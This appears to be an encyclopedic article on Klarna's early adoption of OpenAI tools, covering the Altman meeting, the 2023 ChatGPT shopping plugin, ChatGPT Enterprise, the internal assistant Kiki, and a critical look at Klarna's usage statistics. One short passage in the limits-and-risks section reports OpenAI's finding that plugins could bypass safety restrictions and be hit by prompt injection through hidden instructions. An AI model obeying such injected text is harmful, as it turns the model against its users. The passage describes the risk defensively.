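# Sebastian Siemiatkowski and Klarna's company-wide adoption of OpenAI tools in 2023

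## Klarna's approach to OpenAI in early 2023

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company best known for "buy now, pay later", which lets shoppers receive goods first and pay Klarna afterwards, often in four interest-free instalments. In early 2023 its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, flew to San Francisco to see Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and offered Klarna as a test customer. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. Within about a year Klarna had a shopping add-on inside ChatGPT, OpenAI tools for all its staff and an internal assistant called Kiki that ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was presenting Klarna to other businesses as an example. The story of how this adoption began, and nearly all the figures on it, come from Klarna, OpenAI or their investors.

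### Klarna's business and its losses

Siemiatkowski got the idea for Klarna while selling debt collection by phone. He recalled in Acquired's podcast interview *Building a Disruptive Payments Company (with Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski)* (2024) that around 2003 he called Swedish businesses for a firm that chased unpaid invoices and lent money against them. Established companies saw little reason to switch suppliers, but small online shops needed help because their customers were wary of entering card details on unfamiliar websites. Swedish mail-order catalogues had long let people inspect goods before paying, and in 2005 he and two friends founded Klarna to let online shoppers do the same. Klarna bought the customer's debt from the shop, took on the risk of non-payment and handled the invoicing. At first it paid the shop only about three weeks later, so merchants were in effect funding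 Klarna.

Klarna now holds a Swedish banking licence, as American Banker's *Klarna's plans for ChatGPT's corporate iteration* noted. In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm and Klarna shareholder, Siemiatkowski said the company had about $100 billion of payments, half a million merchants, 4,000 employees and 100 million consumers (*Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*). Klarna's press releases of 2022 and 2023 claimed 150 million consumers, so its round numbers need some care.

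Klarna made a profit in each of its first 14 years, according to its July 2022 financing announcement. Its losses began in 2019 with its expansion into the United States, according to Fortune's *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024). Investors still valued the company at $45.6 billion in June 2021. *Sweden's Klarna to lay off 10% of staff, Dagens Industri reports* (Ahlander, 2022) put that year's operating loss at 6.58 billion Swedish kronor. In May 2022, Klarna told its staff in a recorded message that one in ten would lose their jobs. BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession* (2022) put the number at around 700 out of 7,000. Klarna blamed inflation, the war in Ukraine and weaker consumer confidence.

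Two months later, Klarna raised $800 million at a valuation of $6.7 billion, down 85%, which Axios (2022) called one of the most extreme falls in any private company's price. Its operating loss for 2022 grew by 59% to 10.5 billion kronor, or roughly $1 billion. Klarna said it aimed to be profitable again by the summer of 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Payments firm Klarna posts smaller fourth quarter loss, eyes return to profit* (2023).

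Klarna (2023) reported an operating profit of 130 million kronor for July to September 2023, compared with a loss of 2 billion in the same months of 2022. It still lost 2.5 billion kronor over the full year, 76% less than in 2022. Klarna made its first annual profit since 2018 in 2024, earning $21 million, according to the stock market filing that Electronic Payments International summarised.

Klarna's own accounts of 2023 suggest that its recovery came mostly from changes in its lending, although Hogg suggested that the company "might have Sam Altman and OpenAI to thank" as it approached profitability. Klarna had begun tightening its credit rules in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, and most of its loans are so short that a new rule affects 70% of the balance sheet within three months, as its February 2023 results release explained. By the profitable quarter, credit losses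 had fallen by 56% relative to the value of goods sold, while revenue had grown by 30%. Klarna mentioned AI in that quarter's release as a set of shopping features, but put no money figure on them. AI did not cause the 2022 layoffs either. Siemiatkowski, who put those cuts at around 800 people, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that people had conflated two separate things.

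Klarna's losses explain why Siemiatkowski sought out OpenAI. He did so at the end of the worst year in the company's history, having publicly promised that it would stop losing money within months.

### ChatGPT and the API

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free website on 30 November 2022. Users typed a question or instruction in ordinary language, got a written reply, and could then ask for changes or follow up. The website ran on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which OpenAI had trained further on people's judgments of which answers were better. ChatGPT could draft a letter, condense a long document or write working computer code. It could also produce false statements in the same confident tone as accurate ones, and it had no access to current prices or any company's private records.

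Typing into a website is of limited use to a bank with millions of customers. To put a model inside its own services, a company uses an API, a connection through which its software sends requests to another company's software. If a Klarna customer asked about a refund, for example, Klarna's software would send OpenAI the question, instructions on how to answer it and any relevant material from Klarna's records and manuals. OpenAI's computers would run the model on this text and send back a reply, which Klarna's software could then show to the customer, pass to an employee or discard.

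*ChatGPT for Big Biz*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasted the $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT Plus with API access, which OpenAI priced per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. A company using the API therefore pays for the amount of text it sends and receives, regardless of how many people use the service.

The model does not learn about the company from these exchanges, so every request has to include all the information it needs. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Siemiatkowski compared it to an employee who arrives each morning having forgotten everything about Klarna. He said the manuals therefore had to be good enough for a stranger to answer correctly from them, however slowly. Much of the work of adopting such a model thus falls on the customer, who first has to put its own documents in order.

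### The meeting with Altman

The Sequoia interview also has Siemiatkowski's fullest account of how he reached Altman. In November 2022 he saw people on Twitter recommending ChatGPT, tried it, and found it more impressive than his first use of Google some twenty years before. In the new year he decided that Klarna had to act and that he should see Altman quickly, because he thought Altman would soon be impossible to get hold of.

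Sequoia Capital's stakes in both companies helped Siemiatkowski approach OpenAI. Sequoia had first invested in Klarna in 2010 and was its biggest investor, having put in about $500 million over the years, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital Reaps $2.7 Billion Gain on Klarna Bet in IPO* (2025). It had held its stake in OpenAI since 2021. Siemiatkowski called the shared shareholder "a good opener" but did not say who made the introduction.

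Siemiatkowski flew to San Francisco solely to meet Altman but pretended to have other business there. He had booked two hours but had only 30 minutes by the time he arrived because, as he told it, Altman's secretary kept moving him down the list. He argued that a European bank would be a great client on which to test OpenAI's products, and in return he wanted Klarna to try the newest ones as they appeared. His account does not include Altman's answer or mention any contract or price. In his account, the meeting resulted in a joint Slack channel where the two companies could write to each other directly while Klarna experimented.

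A bank was an unlikely choice. Banks answer to financial supervisors, and in Europe they must also follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so sending customers' details to an American start-up raises questions that a games company would hardly face. Siemiatkowski later heard that people at OpenAI had reacted with "Really? A European bank?", as he recounted in Fortune's *Klarna's CEO learned valuable leadership lessons on a Toyota factory floor* (2024).

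Siemiatkowski also told Altman that AI was going to affect jobs, and that if OpenAI wanted people to like the technology, it should start with the occupations they hate most. He named chief executives, bankers and lawyers, and pointed out that he was both a chief executive and a banker. If AI replaced those jobs, he said, "nobody will make a big fuss about it." He was joking, but his point about public opinion was serious, and Klarna's own experience later supported it. When the company posted on Twitter that it needed fewer photographers and copywriters for everyday marketing, the reaction was what he called "violent". Klarna became best known for automating customer service, which agents at outside contractors had handled.

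The meeting probably took place between January and mid-March 2023, though no version of the story includes its date. Siemiatkowski says the decision to approach Altman came after the Christmas holidays. On 23 March 2023, Klarna (2023) announced its ChatGPT shopping plugin and said its engineers had already been working with OpenAI.

### How the story changed in the telling

The first published version of Siemiatkowski's promise to Altman is more formal than the later ones. In a Klarna press release of 30 August 2023, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna is the only bank among ChatGPT Enterprise launch customers*, he said Klarna wanted to be OpenAI's "best customer". By February 2024, the line had become "I want Klarna to be your favorite guinea pig", as quoted in Fortune's newsletter in *Klarna's CEO embraced AI by telling OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Garfinkle, 2024). He used the guinea pig wording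 again with Sequoia, and in September 2025, just before Klarna's stock market listing, in Sourcery's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Their Blockbuster IPO*.

A best customer buys a lot, while a guinea pig agrees to try things that may not work. A bank's press office would understandably prefer the first description in a release about protected company data, and a founder talking to technology investors would understandably prefer the second. Siemiatkowski may have said both.

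Other details also vary between accounts. The appointment was for two hours in the Sequoia and Fortune interviews but three in the show notes of Grit, a podcast from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. A chapter title in the Sourcery episode adds a dinner at Altman's house, which is missing from the Sequoia account. These differences aren't suspicious in an anecdote that someone has told for years, and the 30 minutes stay the same, but they mean that the quoted pitch is not a reliable record of the words spoken.

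There does not seem to be a second public account of the meeting, from Altman or anyone else. OpenAI's customer page, *Klarna*, repeats word for word a sentence from Klarna's August 2023 release about Siemiatkowski immediately seeing ChatGPT's potential, but stops before the part where he contacts Altman. OpenAI gave American Banker no comment for its article on Klarna's plans. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, praised Klarna as "at the very forefront among our partners" in adopting AI, according to VKTR's *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. His remark confirms that the companies had a close relationship by then, but not how it started.

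Siemiatkowski gave the fullest account of the approach in an interview with Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, both listed on Sequoia Capital's website as partners responsible for OpenAI. They had a financial interest in both Klarna and OpenAI, and they did not press him on his account.

### What each side stood to gain

Any business that signed up and paid could use OpenAI's models through its API, so Klarna did not need Altman's permission. The meeting could also give Klarna early access to new products and direct contact with the people who built them.

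Siemiatkowski told Fortune that there was not enough electricity or processing power to serve every company that wanted AI, and that a customer who was easy to work with and "just" wanted to buy found it easier to get a share. If he was right, Klarna's friendliness also helped it secure supply, an advantage that a later or more hesitant customer would have missed. His account is the only evidence for this.

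Besides its immediate need to save money, Klarna had an older worry about banking. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that Klarna's managers had concluded in 2015 that a digital assistant would one day tell people when another bank's mortgage was cheaper and move it for them as soon as they agreed. Much of the profit in banking depends on customers not bothering to switch, so such an assistant would eliminate a good part of it. Klarna wanted to be the company that offered the assistant. ChatGPT led him to think this would happen sooner than they had expected, which made it risky for Klarna to wait and see what competitors did.

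OpenAI benefited most clearly from feedback. Klarna's engineers experimented with the APIs and told OpenAI how they worked in practice and what could work better. There was probably a commercial benefit too, though Siemiatkowski did not put it this way. He said many companies were still holding back over data protection and hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. His own staff had raised "tons of these concerns" about data at the start, and Klarna had to satisfy the GDPR before it could encourage everyone to experiment. This made Klarna a useful example for OpenAI to give hesitant companies, as a regulated bank that had worked through its data concerns and gone ahead.

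## The ChatGPT shopping plugin and what replaced it

The first public result of Klarna's contact with OpenAI was a shopping plugin that let ChatGPT fetch products and prices from Klarna during a conversation. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch post of 23 March 2023, listed twelve outside companies that had built the first plugins, including Klarna, Expedia, Instacart, Shopify and Slack. OpenAI also ran two plugins of its own, a web browser and a tool for running code.

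OpenAI first offered plugins to a small number of developers and ChatGPT Plus subscribers from a waiting list. Klarna said its plugin would go first to Plus subscribers in the United States and Canada, so shoppers in Sweden, its home market, had to wait. On 12 May OpenAI began opening plugins to all Plus subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Subscribers then had to turn plugins on in the settings, select them from a menu and install Klarna's from the plugin store.

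Siemiatkowski said in Klarna's announcement that the plugin passed his "mom test", meaning that his mother would understand it and benefit from it. The conversation may well have been that simple, but getting to it required a $20 monthly subscription and several steps through a panel of experimental features, which was a lot to ask of a casual shopper.

By August 2023, Klarna was calling itself the first fintech company in the world, and the first European company in any industry, to launch a ChatGPT plugin. It made the claim in a press release that FF News reproduced, and OpenAI repeated it on its customer page. OpenAI's launch list supports the claim, since the other eleven companies were North American and none was mainly a finance company. But all twelve launched on the same day, so Klarna was first only in the sense that it was in OpenAI's initial group.

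### How the plugin worked

Plugins gave ChatGPT access to current prices, which it otherwise lacked. OpenAI compared them to "eyes and ears" that supplied information too recent or too specific to be in the model's training data.

To build a ChatGPT plugin, a company needed an API that ChatGPT could call and two files describing it. The first, a short manifest, contained the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, details such as whether users had to log in, and a link to the second file. The second file used a standard machine-readable format called OpenAPI to list the requests Klarna's API would accept, the information each request could contain, and what the API would return.

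Users chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation. OpenAI's software then added their documentation to the text the model received with the user's question. Based on that documentation and the conversation, the model produced a request to Klarna when the user seemed to want product suggestions, so nobody had to write rules for which questions should go to Klarna.

Klarna's computers searched its catalogue and sent back a list of products as structured data. The model used this list to write an ordinary reply with links to Klarna's search and comparison site, where the shopper could compare prices across retailers. If the suggestions were wrong, the shopper could say so and the model could search again. On its customer page, OpenAI gave the example of a shopper who asks for sneakers under $150 and then narrows the choice by chatting.

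### A search for T-shirts

The documentation of LangChain, which makes open-source tools for building software on language models, includes a complete record of one such search. Outside developers produced it by using their own program to connect one of OpenAI's models to Klarna's plugin files, so it shows the same interface in use but not what ChatGPT itself would have written.

The developers asked what T-shirts were available in Klarna. Their program first fetched Klarna's description of the plugin, which recommended it for "any shopping or researching purpose". The description asked the model to leave out articles and prepositions when searching, and to show users the links that came back. A request could have three parameters:

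- the search words, between 2 and 100 characters long, which were compulsory
- the number of products to return, which was optional
- a budget, also optional, which set the maximum price in local currency

The model sent only the search words "t shirts". Klarna returned five products, each with a name, a price, a link and a few attributes such as material and colour.

| Product | Price | Within a $20 budget? |
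|---|---|---|
| Lacoste men's pack of plain T-shirts | $26.60 | No |
| Hanes men's six-pack | $13.82 | Yes |
| Nike boy's Jordan T-shirts | $14.99 | Yes |
| Polo men's three-pack | $29.95 | No |
| adidas men's three-pack | $14.99 | Yes |

If the user had mentioned a $20 limit, the model could have put that number in the budget field, which would have left only the Hanes, Nike and adidas products from this list. Klarna applied the filter before replying, so a real search might also have returned other T-shirts within the limit in place of the two that exceeded it.

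Every link ended with the tag "utm_source=openai". Websites use tags like this to record where visitors came from, so Klarna could tell which shoppers had clicked through from ChatGPT.

The final answer used little of the data behind it, listing the five product names in one sentence without prices or links, even though Klarna had used its description to request the links. Klarna could supply good data and instructions, but the shopper's answer still depended on the model.

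Klarna seems to have tried to control this more closely. Another version of the plugin's description, apparently a later one, had the model write three paragraphs: a list of results with links, a short comparison beginning "In summary", and a follow-up question. That version accepted a minimum as well as a maximum price, and covered the United States, Britain, Germany, Sweden and Denmark.

### Limits and risks

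The plugin could not take payments. A shopper who liked one of the T-shirts had to follow the link to Klarna's comparison site, choose a retailer and buy from it. The conversation did not involve Klarna's pay-later business. Klarna stood to gain visitors to its recently launched comparison tool.

Klarna also promised a "highly personalized" experience, which is hard to reconcile with the interface. The method in LangChain's example worked only for plugins that needed no login, so Klarna had no account to match with the search, and none of the three parameters described the shopper. Any personalization had to come from the model choosing suitable search words based on what the user had typed.

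OpenAI disclosed that its testers had found dangers in connecting a model to outside services. Plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent or spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse the information they received, and carry out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI gave these findings as one reason for giving users access gradually.

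Most of these dangers were small with Klarna's plugin because it could only look up products. It could not send emails or spend money, and it received only a few search words. Prompt injection was still possible in principle, since the model read product names and attributes from outside OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI dropped plugins

Within weeks of the May opening, Altman reportedly had doubts about the whole plugin format. Raza Habib, head of the AI company Humanloop, described a discussion he joined with Altman and 20 other developers in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). According to Habib, Altman thought that the use of plugins other than browsing suggested they did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them enough to keep using them. Altman added that many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT in their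 apps.

Habib later removed the details from Humanloop's website at OpenAI's request, though a saved copy survives. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* presented the remark as a direct quotation from an interview, but Habib had paraphrased a group discussion. When Altman judged the plugins, most Plus subscribers had been able to install them for a few weeks at most.

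The experience of one developer, Willison, matched the remark. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, a note of 8 June 2023, he said he used browsing and the code tool every day but had not stuck with any plugin from an outside company. He quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while those who don't find it hard to steer the model by chatting.

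The first half of this applies well to shopping, because someone looking for a particular shoe in a particular size could use the filters on Klarna's own site. The second half is more doubtful, because undecided shoppers were the people Klarna hoped to help. Its announcement gave the example of finding a present for a niece who loves unicorns, a task for which a conversation could plausibly work better than a search box. Willison's habits are weak evidence here, since he was a programmer describing his own use.

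On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up with their own instructions, extra knowledge and skills without writing code. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen the same day, and emailed plugin developers shortly before Christmas asking them to turn their work into GPTs. Like plugins, GPTs could call an outside company's API, and OpenAI told developers that much of the setup was similar.

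OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. From 19 March, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. Klarna's plugin had lasted just over a year. OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 plugins at that point, compared with hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

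It is unclear whether Klarna converted its plugin into a GPT. OpenAI describes a "shopping plugin" on its customer page but in the next sentence refers to users who have "the GPT" installed. Klarna may have converted it, or someone at OpenAI may have used the newer word for the plugin.

### The Shopping Search app of 2026

Klarna launched another shopping product in ChatGPT on 20 May 2026, about two years after the plugin closed. It had already been preparing its product data for AI systems more generally. In December 2025 it published the Agentic Product Protocol, an open standard meant to help AI agents find and compare goods, as Payment Expert's *Has Klarna just handed AI the keys to every store?* (2025) reported. Two days later, OpenAI began accepting outside developers' apps for a new directory inside ChatGPT, which it described in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

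The new Klarna Shopping Search app draws on more than 100 million products and 400 million merchant listings in 13 markets, according to Klarna (2026). A user connects the app once and then describes what they want. The app shows pictures of products in the conversation, with current prices, availability and offers from different merchants.

The app connects to Klarna through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools. Klarna runs an MCP server, a program that lists the operations it can perform, such as a product search, with a description of each and the information it needs. ChatGPT reads the list, requests an operation when it fits the conversation, and uses the results in its answer. According to Digital Commerce 360, AI agents can use MCP to access product catalogues, prices and stock information in real time.

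This is much the same sequence as in 2023, but OpenAI designed the plugin manifest for its own product, while other companies' AI systems can also use MCP. A company can therefore build one MCP server and connect it to several assistants. When OpenAI launched plugins, it said it expected open standards of this kind to emerge and called its own design an early attempt.

The biggest change for shoppers is that links now go straight to the merchant. The plugin sent them to Klarna's comparison site, while the app makes the comparison inside ChatGPT. Klarna also offers merchants sponsored placements, which it says it labels clearly, alongside results ranked by relevance. Klarna can therefore earn money from a search even if the shopper doesn't pay with Klarna.

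Payment still takes place outside the chat. OpenAI's December 2025 rules required developers to send users to their own websites or apps to buy physical goods. Google's Universal Cart, which it presented the day before Klarna's launch, instead lets people buy from several merchants in one place, as Digital Commerce 360 noted. Klarna has since announced an assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds products and buys them, and opened a waiting list for it on 17 November (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

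OpenAI has brought back the word "plugin" with a different meaning. In July 2026, it replaced the app directory with a plugin directory, without affecting existing app connections. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a package that can combine apps with reusable instructions, while an app is the connection to an outside service. Klarna's 2023 plugin was closer to what OpenAI now calls an app.

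### Usage and sales

There seem to be no public figures for how many people used either product or how much they bought through it. OpenAI gives detailed numbers for Klarna's customer service assistant and for Klarna employees' use of AI, but none for the plugin. Altman's reported remark is the closest evidence about usage, but it covered outside plugins as a group.

Klarna's launch release for the 2026 app gives the size of the catalogue but no information about early users. It reports that traffic from AI platforms to retail sites grew by nearly 700% in the 2025 holiday season, and that these shoppers were 31% more likely to buy. Those figures describe online retail as a whole before the app existed. David Sykes, Klarna's chief commercial officer, said that a shopper who would have spent twenty minutes comparing tabs now gets an answer in one conversation, but he offered no measurements.

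Klarna's headline figures don't separate out the app either. Klarna (2026) reported $36.6 billion in purchases and $1.04 billion in revenue for the second quarter, which included the app's first six weeks. For the third quarter, PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) highlighted the $4.5 billion that customers spent on Klarna's card. Klarna probably knows at least how many visitors the original plugin brought, because it tagged every link.

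## Putting OpenAI tools in the hands of Klarna's staff

In spring 2023, as the shopping plugin reached its first users, Klarna also began encouraging its employees to try OpenAI's models. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that once Klarna had settled its data protection questions, he wanted everyone in the company to experiment. His slogan was "test, test, test and explore".

Klarna asked staff to choose an idea they were passionate about, even one with little bearing on its main business, rather than having managers assign projects. Siemiatkowski accepted that some people would be keener than others. By early 2024 the company had "something like 100-plus initiatives in development", its head of AI, Martin Elwin, told the London newspaper City A.M. Elwin said that other companies were setting up AI departments, but that Klarna couldn't see how to change the whole business from the centre.

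By the end of August 2023, 2,500 of Klarna's 5,000 or so employees had access to OpenAI's API, according to the Klarna release in FF News. Klarna said the API was faster, more reliable and more secure than the consumer version of ChatGPT. Using an API requires writing software, and Klarna did not explain what its non-programmers were using.

### What ChatGPT Enterprise added

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for organisations, on 28 August 2023, with a quotation from Siemiatkowski on the launch page. Klarna made it available to all its staff. It kept the familiar ChatGPT screen but gave Klarna more control over what happened behind it.

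For a bank, the most important part was probably how OpenAI handled data. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train its models on customers' data or conversations. It encrypted conversations in storage and in transit, and complied with SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine how a supplier protects data.

Klarna could also manage thousands of accounts from one console. Employees could log in through the company's own system (single sign-on), so Klarna didn't have to rely on each of them to protect a separate password. A dashboard showed how much people used the product. Some of Klarna's later usage figures may have come from it, though the company has not explained how it counted.

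Enterprise customers had unlimited use of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at up to twice the usual speed. They could enter texts of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 English words), which was four times the previous limit and enough for a long contract. They also had unlimited use of a tool that analysed data by writing and running code.

The first version of ChatGPT Enterprise could not connect to a company's own applications and documents, though OpenAI listed this as a planned feature. An employee could paste in a manual and ask about it, but ChatGPT could not look up which Klarna team ran a particular system. It could also still hallucinate, according to a note beneath Computer Weekly's *Thousands of Klarna staff access ChatGPT Enterprise*. Some of the most useful tools at Klarna were therefore ones that employees built themselves by combining OpenAI's models with Klarna's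 own information.

### The dispute helper

One of the more enthusiastic teams chose dispute resolution. When a customer says a package never came and the shop insists it was sent, Klarna has to decide who bears the cost. Siemiatkowski compared the job to running a "small mini court". Employees had to collect evidence and exchange many emails with both sides. Customers waited a long time for a decision, and there was always a backlog.

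The team built an assistant that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to answer from. In a case like the missing package, such a program might gather the order, the messages from both sides, the delivery record and Klarna's rules on lost parcels, and ask the model to weigh them. The model would return a summary or a suggested decision, but an employee still decided the case.

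Siemiatkowski credited the team with finding the method before it had its present name, but researchers at Facebook had introduced it under that name in 2020. Still, few companies were using it in early 2023.

Within two months the team was demonstrating the helper to colleagues, and Klarna put it into use. About two months after that, the team wrote on Slack that it had run out of cases and asked for more. Siemiatkowski said this had never happened before. He also thought the decisions were better, because the helper made sure staff considered all the relevant information.

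An empty queue is better evidence than most of what Klarna has published about its internal tools, because it reflects finished work rather than how many people opened a program. But the claim rests on one executive's recollection, and he did not give the number of cases, the error rate, or how many decisions customers or shops later challenged. A team can also clear a backlog by deciding cases too hastily.

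### Customer chats and the disclosure bug

Klarna then asked the same team to try answering customers' questions directly. This was a bigger step, because a customer may act on a poor answer that an employee can ignore. The work led to the customer service assistant whose first results Klarna announced in February 2024.

Klarna had a rule that customers should always know whether they were talking to AI or to a person. During testing, a bug meant that in a few thousand conversations it wasn't clear to customers that the replies came from AI. Siemiatkowski said this was unintended. Klarna read the transcripts and concluded that the AI was doing "a heck of a good job". The company had decided that customers must be at least as satisfied with the AI as with human agents, and the results made it less nervous about a full launch.

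Siemiatkowski said that many customers who know they have reached a chatbot immediately type "Agent", often because other companies' chatbots have served them badly. Customers in the accidental test didn't know, so they had no such reason to give up early, and their conversations were a better guide to the quality of the answers than a properly labelled test would have been. The test was still rough, because Klarna judged the transcripts itself and has not published the comparison with human agents.

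Klarna also got this evidence by breaking its promise to those customers. Siemiatkowski described the episode as one of "a few lucky shots along the way" and did not say whether Klarna told the customers afterwards.

### An interviewer in place of staff surveys

Another early project dealt with employee surveys, which Siemiatkowski said everyone in a big company hates. When a form asks people to rate their job from one to five, managers have to guess what a three means. Klarna's staff built an interviewer on top of ChatGPT and invited every employee to spend 30 minutes describing what it was like to work there. The tool then summarised the company's strengths and weaknesses based on their answers.

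A human interviewer would have needed 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to interview 5,000 employees. The model could ask follow-up questions and hold many conversations at once. But employees may not have been frank with a program belonging to their employer. Siemiatkowski didn't say how many took part or what Klarna changed as a result.

### Kiki

Klarna launched Kiki, its internal assistant, in June 2023, more than two months before ChatGPT Enterprise came out. Kiki answers employees' questions about the company, such as how many people work in a department, what a team is doing or what steps to follow when launching a new system.

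The information for such answers was scattered across many pieces of software, and much of it was inconsistent. Klarna therefore began to bring it together in a knowledge graph, which stores items such as teams and systems along with the links between them. It used database software from Neo4j. In such a graph, each person is linked to a team and each team to its projects, so a program can follow the links from a person to their team's projects.

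To answer a question such as "What is my team working on?", Kiki has to identify the employee, find their team and collect what the graph holds on its projects. It also uses semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning even if the wording differs, so a question about "time off" can find a page headed "annual leave". One of OpenAI's models then writes an answer from this material. In a May 2024 release, which FF News published as *90% of Klarna Staff Are Using AI Daily*, Klarna said this took between one and five seconds.

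Employees can ask Kiki questions in Slack or on an internal website that looks much like Wikipedia. The site also has the articles themselves, so employees can check an answer against its source.

The tidying-up also affected what software Klarna bought. The company moved data out of Salesforce, its customer-tracking system, and out of the personnel system Workday, because Kiki needed to know about teams and reporting lines. Neo4j's *At Klarna, we’re transforming the way we collaborate with our GenAI chatbot* reported that Klarna dropped more than 1,200 systems, but Neo4j was advertising its own product, and the number came from Siemiatkowski's posts on X.

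Klarna saved less than one might expect from that number. Siemiatkowski said that replacing Salesforce with data tools built using AI had saved about $2 million, and that investors would not be cheering about it, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). He had told Sequoia Capital that the point was to have fewer places to look for information. Klarna also remained a Salesforce customer because it still used Slack, which Salesforce owns.

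### What different departments did with the tools

Klarna said in a May 2024 release that 92.6% of its communications staff, 87.9% of its marketing staff and 86.4% of its legal staff used generative AI. The company-wide figure was 87%, so these three non-technical departments were close to the average. The figures don't support Verdict's conclusion that non-technical staff were the main users. Klarna didn't publish the size of the departments, and the decimal places may make percentages based on few people seem more precise than they are. In a team of 27, for example, the rate would be 92.6% if two people didn't use the tools.

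The lawyers used ChatGPT Enterprise to write first drafts of common contract types. Selma Bogren, a senior lawyer at Klarna, said that starting a contract from scratch or from a template took an hour, while she could adapt a ChatGPT draft in about ten minutes. She said the draft could also fit the case more closely than a template.

That time is her own estimate, and Klarna did not say how many contracts it covered. Gale (2024), in *Swedish payments unicorn Klarna is using ChatGPT to draft legal contracts*, found it surprising that a company would admit to using the tools for such sensitive work, and recalled a Colorado lawyer who lost his job after ChatGPT invented cases for his court papers. Klarna's lawyers did not use it for final drafts, so a person could catch such mistakes. Checking also takes time, so the ten minutes are a saving only if they include enough checking.

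The communications team had ChatGPT judge whether press articles were positive or negative for Klarna. Its head, Filippa Bolz, called the results "really objective", but offered no comparison with human readers. Siemiatkowski said a few people in marketing could now take a campaign from idea to launch in about a week, when it had sometimes taken a month or two. He was less impressed with the models' writing, which he thought was good enough for millions of product descriptions but too average for an advertisement that had to be funny.

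### The daily use rate

Klarna's best-known measure of internal adoption is the share of employees who use generative AI every day. That share rose quickly, but its definition kept changing.

| Date | Share of staff | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 50% | Daily |
| Early 2024 | About 75% | Regular |
| May 2024 | 87%, rounded to 90% | "In their daily work" |
| August 2024 | 96% | In some way at work |

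The first figure is unclear. In its August 2023 release, Klarna said 2,500 employees had access to the API. Siemiatkowski then used the same number for employees "using their Open AI account", and in the next sentence said that only 50% used it daily. All three can be true only if everyone with access used it every day, which is unlikely in August, when many Swedes are still on holiday. More likely, he counted everyone with an account as a user, and the real daily rate was lower than 50%.

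The three-quarters figure that Elwin gave City A.M. in early 2024 referred to regular use. In May, Klarna claimed in a headline that 90% of its staff used AI daily, but in the text below it wrote that 87% used AI "in their daily work". The second wording is weaker, because it could fairly describe someone who used AI twice a week. OpenAI kept the stronger version on its customer page, writing that 90% of employees use its tools "daily".

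Finovate's *Almost 90% of Klarna Staff Use Kiki The Company's Internal AI* changed the meaning further by applying the 87% to Kiki alone, although Klarna had given a separate figure of 85% for Kiki. Neo4j presented the three departments' rates as if they were for Kiki too.

The 96% figure comes from the prospectus that Klarna filed in March 2025 for its stock market listing, as Banking Dive reported, and was about seven months old by then. Its definition is the loosest of the four because it includes any employee who used AI "in some way", even if they had only asked ChatGPT to reword a single email.

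The company was shrinking at the same time. Siemiatkowski said in August 2024 that it had gone from about 5,000 active positions to about 3,800 in a year, almost entirely because it did not replace people who left, according to The Star's *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). The share of staff using the tools nearly doubled over that year, but the number of users rose by less than half, from 2,500 to about 3,650 (96% of 3,800). If all 2,500 had stayed and nobody else had started using the tools, the share would still have reached 66%.

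### How often people asked Kiki

Klarna said in May 2024 that Kiki had answered more than 250,000 questions since June 2023, at 2,000 a day. (The copy of the release in FF News has 230,000.) Over about eleven months, 250,000 questions average roughly 750 a day, or a little over 1,000 per working day. The 2,000 must therefore be a recent rate, which would mean that use had grown a good deal since the launch.

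Even 2,000 questions a day is modest for a company of that size. If 85% of about 4,000 employees used Kiki, each of those 3,400 users asked about 0.6 questions a day, or three in a five-day week. Some of the questions may have come from people outside the company. Klarna said its customer service agents also used Kiki, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that those agents work for outside contractors.

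At 2,000 questions a day, no more than half of the staff could have used Kiki on any one day. Most of the claimed daily use must have been of ChatGPT Enterprise or other tools. The claim that "85% of employees use Kiki" suggests more frequent use than the question count supports. Kiki could still be useful to employees who rarely used it. Someone may need to ask only once who runs a system, and a quick answer could save an hour of messages.

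### Why use does not measure productivity

A use rate measures how many people opened a tool. It counts an employee who asked for a synonym the same as one who drafted five contracts, and it leaves out the time people spend correcting bad answers. Siemiatkowski said in August 2023 that he was closely following how many Klarna employees used their accounts. Employees knew this, so they had a good reason to log in even if the tool didn't help them.

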